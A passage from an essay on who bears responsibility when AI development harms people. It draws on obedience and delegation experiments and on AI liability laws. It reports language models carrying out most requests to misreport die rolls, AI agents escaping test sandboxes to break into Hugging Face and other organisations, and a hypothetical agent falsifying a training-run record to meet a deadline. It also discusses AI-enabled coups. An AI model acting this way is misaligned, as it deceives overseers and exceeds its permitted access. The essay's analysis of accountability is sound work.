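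The case for leniency is especially strong for covert programmes, because often only the participants know that the programme exists. If they expect punishment whatever they do, they have a strong reason to keep it hidden. But leniency also lets a guilty person escape punishment by accusing others, and may tempt them to exaggerate. Excluding originators, as the antitrust policy does, partly answers this objection. In the worked case, that exclusion would rule out the vice-president, who decided to skip the review, and probably the manager if the false name was the manager's idea. The engineer would be a good candidate for leniency.

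A company can also promise not to discipline staff who quickly report their own mistakes. In American aviation, the regulator usually waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, so a similar company scheme would help an engineer who started the run without realising that the review was missing, but not one who knowingly typed the false name.

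The timing of a report should also affect how much we blame the engineer. An engineer who tells the reviewers on the second day of the run gives them a chance to stop it. One who waits until the hospital's network has failed can no longer protect the patients, but can still help investigators find out who gave the orders.

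## How delegation changes conduct, with people and with AI agents

The vice-president in the worked case might have hesitated to type a false project name personally, and the engineer might never have typed one without an instruction. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do more harm when one person decides and another acts. Some recent experiments replace the second person with a machine, just as a company could give the engineer's job to an AI agent.

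### Milgram's variations

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. Each participant, the "teacher", was told to give a "learner" electric shocks for wrong answers, rising to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. An experimenter told hesitant teachers to go on. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that 26 of 40 participants gave the highest shock.

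Milgram tried 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compares them using his archived notes. The table gives some of the results.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
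| Teacher reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room after giving instructions | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, people obeyed less as the victim came closer, and almost everyone obeyed when somebody else pressed the shock switch. Participants who only read the questions were in much the same position as a technician who reserves computers for a run. Some may have thought that leaving would not stop the shocks, so the high obedience rate may partly reflect the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway.

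The results for the two fellow teachers are more encouraging because they suggest that one open objection can make the next easier. Almost nobody gave the maximum shock when free to choose, so most participants did not want to hurt the learner. But they had nothing to gain from a stronger shock, whereas a manager with a deadline gains from skipping a review.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, many doubted that the shocks were real, and the experimenter often departed from his script, according to recordings. But when Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions together, the learner's distance and the indirectness of the teacher's role each still had an effect.

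### Passing on the order

Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann (1974) tested intermediaries in an Australian study in which some students passed on the order to give a shock and others carried it out. About 54% of those who passed on the order continued to the end, compared with 28% of those who pressed the switch. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, notes that 28% is the lowest rate anyone has reported for a standard version of the experiment. The low rate does not undermine the comparison, since both groups took part in the same study, but the evidence comes from a single study of students.

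Supervisors can be just as persistent. In an unpublished 1982 experiment that Blass describes, Shelton had people read a detailed summary of Milgram's work and answer questions about it. She then asked them to supervise a "teacher" giving shocks to a "learner". They knew the learner was acting, but not that the teacher was too. The teacher grew angry and almost tearful, and pleaded to stop, but 22 of the 24 supervisors insisted that the teacher continue to 450 volts. Although they had just read about people obeying an experimenter, they apparently did not notice that they were doing the same. An ethics course may therefore do little to help a manager resist pressure.

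Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they feel responsible to the authority but not for what it tells them to do. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls this explanation "increasingly unconvincing". In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), Reicher, Haslam and Smith argue that participants identified with the experimenter and worked towards goals they believed he wanted. Reminding employees that they are responsible for what they do might help if Milgram is right. But if Reicher and colleagues are right, the greatest risk may come from employees who believe most strongly in the company's mission, such as a manager who might think up the false project name without being asked.

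### Hiring someone to be selfish

In experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a stranger or hired an agent to decide for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* recounts that they tended to choose the agents who would give least. The strangers received significantly less through agents, and in many cases close to nothing. Nobody had to ask an agent to be selfish, because an agent who shared generously could expect to lose the job to one who did not. Similarly, an executive who promotes the managers who always meet their deadlines may encourage managers to neglect safety without ever mentioning it.

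Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) examined whom people blame for a delegated decision. In groups of four, one player could either give everyone five points or give nine each to themselves and a second player and one each to the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. One of the losers could then pay to reduce other players' earnings. If the second player made the unfair choice, the losers punished mainly that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. Participants delegated much more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that they did so partly to avoid blame.

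Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that delegating a decision shifts blame to the second player even when that player can choose only between two unfair outcomes. A board that dismisses the manager in the worked case and keeps the vice-president may be misplacing blame in the same way, since the manager could not have restored the time for a review.

### Who feels responsible

If people who obey feel less responsible, the people giving the orders might feel more responsible. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested this with 36 women who took turns as commander, executor and victim. The victim received real, mildly painful shocks, and each shock earned the people responsible five euro cents.

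Executors rated their responsibility at 89% when they chose freely and 41% when they followed orders. Commanders rated theirs at about 82%. The researchers also measured the "sense of agency", the feeling of having caused something, by asking participants to estimate the time between the key press and a tone. People usually judge this interval to be shorter when they feel they caused the tone. Executors' average estimate was 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders' estimates were about the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. On this measure, executors felt less agency when they obeyed orders, but commanders did not feel more when they gave them.

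The commanders may have reported the responsibility they thought they should feel. The time estimates are harder to fake, but a difference of 50 milliseconds is weak evidence about how a vice-president would behave. The results for conduct were also inconsistent, since participants gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as free executors in the first experiment and fewer in the second.

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, added participants who only relayed the experimenter's order, and sometimes replaced the human executor with a simple robot. Participants rated their responsibility at 81% when they commanded a human, 82% when they commanded a robot, and 56% when they relayed an order. In a second study, commanders and intermediaries did not differ in their sense of agency. Using a robot did not noticeably change how responsible commanders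 felt, though a study with a few dozen participants could easily miss a small difference.

### From the laboratory to a company

Milgram's basic finding has replicated well. Blass found that the share of participants who obeyed fully ranged from 28% to 91% across standard versions of the experiment, with no trend between 1963 and 1985. Both 2018 experiments found that people feel less responsible when they follow orders. The evidence that intermediaries behave worse than executors is weaker, because much of it comes from Kilham and Mann.

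The stakes in these experiments were small sums of money and about half an hour of discomfort. Employees may have a career to lose by refusing, but they also have days to think, colleagues to ask and laws to worry about. The experiments therefore support the claim that distance and shared responsibility make it easier to cause harm, but we cannot use them to estimate how many engineers would enter a false name.

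Some of Milgram's participants may have believed the experimenter's assurance that the shocks were painful but not dangerous. The psychologist V. Lee Hamilton, whom Blass quotes, compared the participants to employees who make an unsafe product and cannot believe that their company would endanger its customers for profit. An engineer may similarly assume that a vice-president would never skip a review that mattered.

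### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. The share who were honest depended on how they gave the instructions:

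- **Reporting the rolls themselves:** about 95% were honest.
- **Writing a rule for each possible roll:** about 75%.
- **Choosing example data to train the program:** about 50%.
- **Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit":** about 15%.

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results among those who did. To cheat by writing rules, participants had to tell the program to report a one as a six. With the dial, they could ask for profit without telling the program to lie. Some may have thought that any setting the researchers offered was allowed, so the dial results probably overstate how dishonest people would be at work. But setting the dial to profit closely resembles the executive's remark that the schedule must hold.

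People who gave instructions in ordinary language were more restrained. By their own account, about a quarter of 390 participants asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for significantly more from machines than from humans. Human agents fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty, although they lost money by refusing, while language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task. In a tax task where cheating took money from the Red Cross, the models carried out about 60%.

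The researchers tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop most of the models from misreporting die rolls. The most effective warning explicitly banned this misreporting and came at the end of the user's instructions. A company that relied on this method would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty and forbid it explicitly.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced, so current models may comply at different rates. The findings about the people giving the instructions should last longer. In a further study, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, as in Hamman's experiments, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

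Delegating to machines can also improve people's conduct. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Setting a policy in advance may help people keep to a plan that benefits everyone. Neither the die-roll task nor hiding a training run from its reviewers has such a shared benefit.

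### When an AI agent replaces an employee

Suppose an AI agent does the engineer's job, and the manager tells it to start the run under another project's name. The agent has no salary or visa to lose, so the manager cannot threaten it. But it also has no fear of prison, and it will not mention the false name to a friend in the safety team. Köbis and colleagues point out that the agent may leave better evidence because the system can log the exact instruction, but this helps investigators only if the manager cannot delete the log.

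The effect on responsibility is greater if an agent replaces the manager. The executive might tell a planning agent to keep the run on schedule. The agent works out that a review would take ten days and files the run under a project that already has approval. A manager who thought of misfiling the run would answer for it, but no person thought of it here, and the executive can truthfully say that she never asked for it.

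She also has no manager to blame. Someone let the agent register training runs without human approval, and someone gave it a deadline with no limits on how to meet it. Those people did not order a false record, so it would be unfair to treat them as if they had. But if they knew such agents sometimes cut corners, they were reckless. The executive should have known that an agent might interpret a deadline more literally than a human manager would.

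### Innocent agents and the responsibility gap

A manager who deceives an engineer into committing a criminal act can be guilty of the crime even though the engineer is innocent. Lawyers call this the doctrine of innocent agency. An AI agent has no guilty mind either, and the law treats it as software, so a manager who tells one to falsify a record is using a tool. Replacing the engineer with an AI agent therefore makes the manager's guilt easier to establish, because no one can argue that an engineer made an independent choice.

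The doctrine works only if somebody behind the innocent agent had the guilty mind the crime requires. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes cases in which nobody may have had one. AI agents can already hire people for errands through online platforms, and one advertised for someone to hand its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Suppose a user sets a legal goal, the AI agent decides that a crime is the best way to achieve it, and a hired worker unknowingly delivers the stolen goods. The worker is innocent, the user did not intend a crime, and the AI agent cannot be guilty.

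Krook calls this a "responsibility gap", a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm caused by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict or control. Just Security warns that victims may have "no obvious person to punish", because the unpredictability of AI systems arguably protects their developers from charges that require knowledge.

The gap seems real for crimes that require knowledge or intention, but much smaller for recklessness and negligence. To be reckless, a developer has to be aware of the risk but does not have to predict exactly what an agent will do, just as Marjorie Knoller did not have to know which neighbour her dogs would attack. People also make the decisions that create the risk, such as how much access to give the agent and whether to test it first.

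A company that supplies the agent to others is harder to hold criminally liable. Just Security contrasts two American prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements to help customers avoid detection, and a jury convicted three of its executives. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as everyone else. By this reasoning, the supplier of a general-purpose agent would probably not be guilty if a customer used it to falsify records, but a supplier that added a feature for hiding training runs from reviewers might be.

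### California's AB 316

California has closed part of the gap in civil cases. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defence that the AI acted autonomously. Les Leopold points out in an opinion piece for Common Dreams that this does not make the company automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

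If the model in the worked case disabled the hospital's network, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had escaped on its own initiative, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the escape. The hospital would reply that the review the developer skipped was meant to find such dangers, and that a company should not benefit from skipping it. The developer might also blame the hospital for leaving its network poorly protected.

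AB 316 does not create a crime or determine which employee should answer for the harm. A hospital could win its case without anyone learning who proposed the false name.

### Harm that nobody ordered

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, during OpenAI's test of its models, differs from the worked case because, as far as anyone has shown, no human ordered it. The doctrines about orders therefore hardly apply to it. Nobody can plead superior orders, nobody passed on an instruction to attack, and it is hard to say who originated the attack.

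The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally or knowingly enter a computer without authorisation. Leopold wants prosecutors to test whether it applies, and executives to face criminal charges when their systems break the law. Fear of prison might well make executives more careful. But a prosecutor would have to connect the break-in to a person who had that intent or knowledge, and someone can run a badly contained test without intending a break-in.

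It is better to ask who approved the test, what they knew about the weaknesses of the closed environment, and who was supposed to be watching. Punishing people for poor supervision does not require pretending that they ordered an attack.

The incident also makes the next one easier to judge. Before July, a developer could argue that the risk of an agent breaking into an unrelated company was only theoretical, but a developer that now runs a similar test with a weaker sandbox or without a review has had a specific warning.

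### Refusal as a check

A secret programme usually needs many people, and any of them may refuse or tell someone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that this dependence on other people has been an important protection against illegal seizures of power. A leader who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The paper also warns that someone could secretly train widely used AI systems to be loyal to that person.

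The same argument applies to a company hiding a dangerous training run. Suppose twenty people work on it and each independently has a one in twenty chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 64%. If AI agents that never report anything replace seventeen of them, the chance falls to about 14%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why refusal can be a useful check even if most people obey, as in Milgram's experiments.

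One response is to build AI agents that refuse too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to obey a broad set of laws, including criminal and constitutional law, even when their users tell them not to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so served the person in charge. The law could set duties for an agent's behaviour and require its developer to build it to meet them, without having to make the agent a legal person or punish it.

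Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its models to behave, applies a similar idea to power. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and that Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks. It is much more cautious about reporting misconduct. Claude may object and decline, but for now Anthropic wants it to rule out unauthorised reports to outsiders because the company does not think Claude's judgement is good enough. A model that followed these rules might refuse to enter the false name, but it would not tell a regulator about it.

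### Who interprets the law, and whether refusal works

Somebody has to decide what the law requires of the agent. In the worked case, lawyers could disagree about whether the missing review was compulsory and whether the vice-president could waive it. An agent that refused whenever it was unsure would block a lot of lawful work. If it refused only obviously illegal acts, it would probably start the run, because any illegality would not be obvious. The rule on manifestly unlawful orders would not stop the engineer for the same reason.

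If the developer decides for the agent instead, the company's lawyers supervise the company. In a government, the agent might have to accept official legal opinions, including bad ones like those that permitted waterboarding. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to the opposite arrangement, in which a private supplier's model overrules a government's lawyers.

These objections are strongest where the law is unclear. They are a poor reason to build an agent that will falsify records or break into hospitals, where the law needs little interpretation. A sensible agent might refuse in clear cases and pause to ask a named human reviewer in doubtful ones. Asking alone would have exposed the missing review.

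The harder problem is reliability. The models that Köbis and colleagues tested usually cheated when people asked them to, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack got around their controls without being asked. A manager can also divide a task so that no single agent sees anything wrong with its part, as managers do with human staff. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. A hundred engineers might include one who objects, but if one copy of a model misses a problem, the other ninety-nine probably will too.

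The people running a covert programme may also control the model, and could retrain it or replace it with a version that does not refuse. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models, not every specialised one, so an unusual internal model may follow different rules. Refusal by AI agents therefore protects against the vice-president only if somebody outside the project would notice a switch to a more obedient agent. For example, the organisation could require safety reviewers to approve any change to the model that registers training runs, and could send them its refusals directly.

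## Personal penalties in AI law, in force and proposed

California can fine the developer in the worked case for skipping a review that its published framework requires, but SB 53 contains no penalty for the vice-president who cancelled the review. Several members of Congress now want to punish individuals too, in some cases with prison.

### Whom the AI statutes penalise

| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty |
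|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these penalties falls on an employee for ordering, starting or hiding a run. Illinois's SB 315, which shares California's definition of a critical safety incident, also regulates developers. An individual can be a provider under the EU Act, but only if they develop a model or market it under their own name. The European Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

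The American penalties are small. Large developers under SB 53 have annual revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of their revenue. An executive might well accept that to avoid a ten-day delay. The European maximum of 3% of turnover is harder to dismiss, since it comes to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

General laws can still be used against individuals. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally as well as the company, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The state is suing under consumer protection law and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

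### China's fines on responsible persons

Chinese technology law routinely penalises individuals as well as companies. In serious cases, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows regulators to fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover. Regulators can also fine "directly responsible" managers and other staff between 100,000 and 1 million yuan each, and bar them from senior posts for a time. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law have similar provisions, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI refer regulators to all three statutes for penalties.

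In July 2022 China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each (about $150,000 at the time). The regulator listed the company's violations in some detail but did not explain what either executive had personally done.

The wording covers both managers and the staff who carry out the work, so it could reach everyone in the worked case from the vice-president to the engineer. It does not require intent, although a general statute on administrative penalties spares people who can prove they were not at fault. The regulator therefore has wide discretion over whom to name. The generative AI rules apply only to services for the public in China, so an internal training run would probably fall outside them.

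### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies signed a "White House Accord on Superintelligence". It commits them to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety, including a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding", MeriTalk reports. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

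The Accord imposes no penalties, but it may make it easier to sue directors under Delaware's duty of oversight. If the developer's safety committee had read that managers were skipping reviews, directors who did nothing would find it harder to deny bad faith.

### What the American bills would change

The Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that legal experts expect any prosecution for the Hugging Face attack under existing law to face an extremely high burden, because nobody seems to have designed the models to break into other networks. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build such models in order to commit crimes. By that standard, the FBI would pursue nobody in the worked case, even if the model disabled a hospital.

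Three proposals would go further. Congress had passed none of them by the start of December.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The second date is inferred from Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, also titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for any person who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the right to exist as a company.

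The summary does not specify what state of mind the offence requires. A court would probably still require one, since American judges presume that a serious crime involves some guilty knowledge, and an attempt normally requires intent. The sponsors compare their penalty with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One such federal offence, helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme, also has a 20-year maximum, but it applies only to people who wilfully take part or knowingly provide support.

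Representative Ro Khanna's proposed **Human Control Over AI Act** would require developers to obtain a federal licence to train and deploy frontier models. According to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, staff who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* quotes CNBC's wording, in which "knowingly" applies to deploying a system but not clearly to disabling a safeguard. The penalties might therefore cover an engineer who accidentally switches off a log while fixing a fault. Khanna had not introduced the bill by 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) described it as planned.

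**The AI Agent Accountability Act.** Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced this bill on 1 October, and Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and failed to build reasonable safeguards against it. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Software cannot be reckless in the legal sense, and Hawley's account refers instead to users who deploy agents recklessly.

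The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already has a recklessness standard, as Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) notes, but it applies to causing the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. The Hawley–Murphy bill would let prosecutors focus on the missing safeguards instead. Its "had reason to know" test is close to negligence, a low standard for a crime punishable by prison.

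Murphy says the bill would make the heads of AI companies develop AI responsibly or "face prison time". That depends on whether "developer" includes a company's executives or only the company. If it means only the company, prosecutors would have to charge the executives as accomplices.

The table shows whom the proposals would probably reach, judging by these descriptions.

| Proposal | Person who decides | Manager who passes it on | Person who carries it out | Person who only hides it |
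|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if hiding counts as circumvention |
| Khanna | Mainly as an accomplice | Mainly as an accomplice | Yes | If they disable logging |
| Hawley–Murphy | If "developer" includes executives | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

Entering a false project name does not obviously disable a log, because the log still records that a run took place. The core provisions of all three proposals also do not cover the policy officer's lie to the regulator. Prosecutors would still have to use general laws on false statements and records.

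The Hawley–Murphy bill also depends on an agent hacking something. If the manager in the worked case skipped the review and the model happened to stay in its sandbox, the bill would probably not apply. Khanna's approach is better suited to preventing accidents because it would punish people for removing a safeguard even if no one has been hurt yet.

Most other federal proposals penalise companies. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Representative Ted Lieu's office published an account that gives the maximum as $20 million per day.

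A law imprisoning AI executives is unlikely before 2029 unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans join Hawley in supporting one. Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

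### Convicting the company for failing to prevent harm

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) proposes a new crime for companies instead. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe takes this structure from a British offence of failing to prevent fraud.

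Nobody would need to identify a person with a guilty mind, so the approach suits cases where no human ordered the attack. The company would also have to produce the evidence, which it usually controls. In the worked case, it would have to explain to a court why a run with no safety review was reasonable.

Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, under which a company would be guilty however careful it had been. He argues that convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. This is a good argument against strict liability for serious crimes. But his proposed offence shares the weakness Thompson finds in blaming organisations, because the vice-president could help cause a conviction and then take a job elsewhere. Slabe does not seem to oppose personal penalties in principle. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter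 laws under which an officer whose negligence causes a death can go to prison for up to 25 years.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to penalise senior bankers, who could say that someone else's department was responsible for a failure. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

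Regulators must approve each senior manager before they start the job. The firm has to submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of, and larger firms must also produce a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise a senior manager by proving three things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
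2. The manager was responsible for the relevant activity at the time.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

The manager need not have known about the breach. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the requirement before the regime began. More junior staff whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers need a yearly certificate of fitness from their employer. Most staff must also follow conduct rules, including one to be open with regulators.

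In the regime's first seven years, regulators apparently fined only two senior managers for breaching its conduct rules. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 after trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, paid £81,620 in 2023 over a botched computer migration that had locked many of the bank's customers out of their accounts in 2018. The regulator found that he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. Regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

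The regulator later penalised Staley for approving a letter from Barclays that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts in finance and set his fine at about £1.1 million.

A similar regime for AI would help most where the worked case is uncertain. The developer would have to name someone responsible for ensuring that no large run starts without its review. If that person were the vice-president, they could not claim that reviews were someone else's job. If it were the executive, a regulator could ask what she had done to stop staff from misfiling runs, and her ignorance of this one would not be a complete answer. The engineer and the policy officer would still be bound by the rule on being open with regulators.

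The responsible corporate officer doctrine also applies to managers who knew nothing about the offence, but a court must usually decide afterwards who had the power to prevent it. A statement of responsibilities settles much of that in advance. Anthropic already has a named Responsible Scaling Officer, but no regulator approves the appointment or can remove the officer for doing the job badly.

### Whether personal penalties deter

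No American or European authority has yet penalised an employee under the main AI statutes, so the evidence on deterrence comes from other industries. A 2016 research review by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues found that punishment alone had no consistent effect on corporate crime, while combinations of measures, such as regular inspections and penalties, worked better. Similarly, research on crime in general commonly finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Having an inspector compare each job with its label may therefore deter more than a 20-year maximum sentence.

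The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reported in 2020 that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the senior managers regime had improved individual behaviour. Firms had a reason to please their regulator, and the survey did not measure how often they broke the rules. Still, the result suggests that a regime with few fines can affect how managers work, perhaps because they have to read and sign a description of their duties.

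American accounting law offers a less encouraging comparison. Since 2002 chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial under this law. Prosecutors still had to prove he knew the reports he signed were false, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 although five of his former finance chiefs had admitted taking part in the fraud.

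A penalty also deters a person less if someone else pays it. British financial firms are not allowed to pay a fine that a regulator imposes on an employee, or to buy insurance against it. American companies can often cover their executives' legal costs and settlements, so a civil penalty on an AI executive might cost her nothing unless the law also barred her company from covering it.

### The objections

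Personal penalties may fall on the wrong people. Khanna's proposal describes the acts of engineers more clearly than those of executives, and a prosecutor can prove who typed a command more easily than what a leader meant by a remark about the schedule. Regulators fined TSB's chief information officer but announced no fine on its chief executive. If a law covers junior staff, it should punish them only if they knew what they were doing, and hold anyone who had the power to stop the run to a stricter standard.

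Safety specialists might also refuse jobs that could make them defendants. Security chiefs raised the same fear after Joseph Sullivan's conviction. The risk is greatest if a company names its head of safety as the responsible person, since the head of safety may have little control over deadlines. Naming the executive who runs model training would put the penalty on someone with more control. British banks still fill their senior posts, though they can afford to pay people for the risk.

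The most serious objection is that people facing prison will hide more. According to Mondaq, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and revealed that its models had broken into three organisations, two of which had not noticed. If Anthropic's executives had expected prosecution, their lawyers might have advised them not to review the tests. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing concealment more heavily than the original failure and treating prompt disclosure leniently, but they cannot remove it, because a person who expects never to be caught gains nothing from leniency.

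Vague standards make these problems worse. The Sanders–Casar summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say today's models already qualify. An engineer can't reasonably risk 20 years in prison on a question that researchers can't settle. A duty not to start a licensed run without a signed review is much clearer.

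Legislators can narrow an offence when someone points out how broad it is. An early version of the GUARD Act, a Senate bill about chatbots and children, would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. Roll Call reports that the Judiciary Committee narrowed the offence to cover people who knowingly provide a chatbot that has such conversations, and approved the bill 22–0.

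### Who is asking for personal penalties

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, published in Fortune, Tsetis (2026) argues that corporate fines are "just another line item" and that executives should face personal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk. This would cover executives who ignore their safety teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators, but not every executive whose system fails. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

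Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol, says that personal liability there made him look for problems that were not on any checklist. He also invests in Anthropic and xAI, and those investments could lose value if the companies' executives became more cautious, which makes his support for personal liability more credible. But he argues that liability builds customers' trust, which would benefit established companies with the money to comply. His account is sincere, but it comes from one founder in an industry where harm from products falls mainly on the people who buy them.

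The politicians have interests too. Sanders, Khanna and Hawley all made their proposals in the two months before an election. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from that election in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Khanna's bill would place independent auditors in every laboratory, and he consulted AI safety groups including METR, which already does similar work.

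The companies have more money at stake than any of these advocates do. Trump argues that new penalties are unnecessary because the companies would not risk their survival. This argument is weakest for an employee who can hide a missed review and leave with valuable shares before anything goes wrong.
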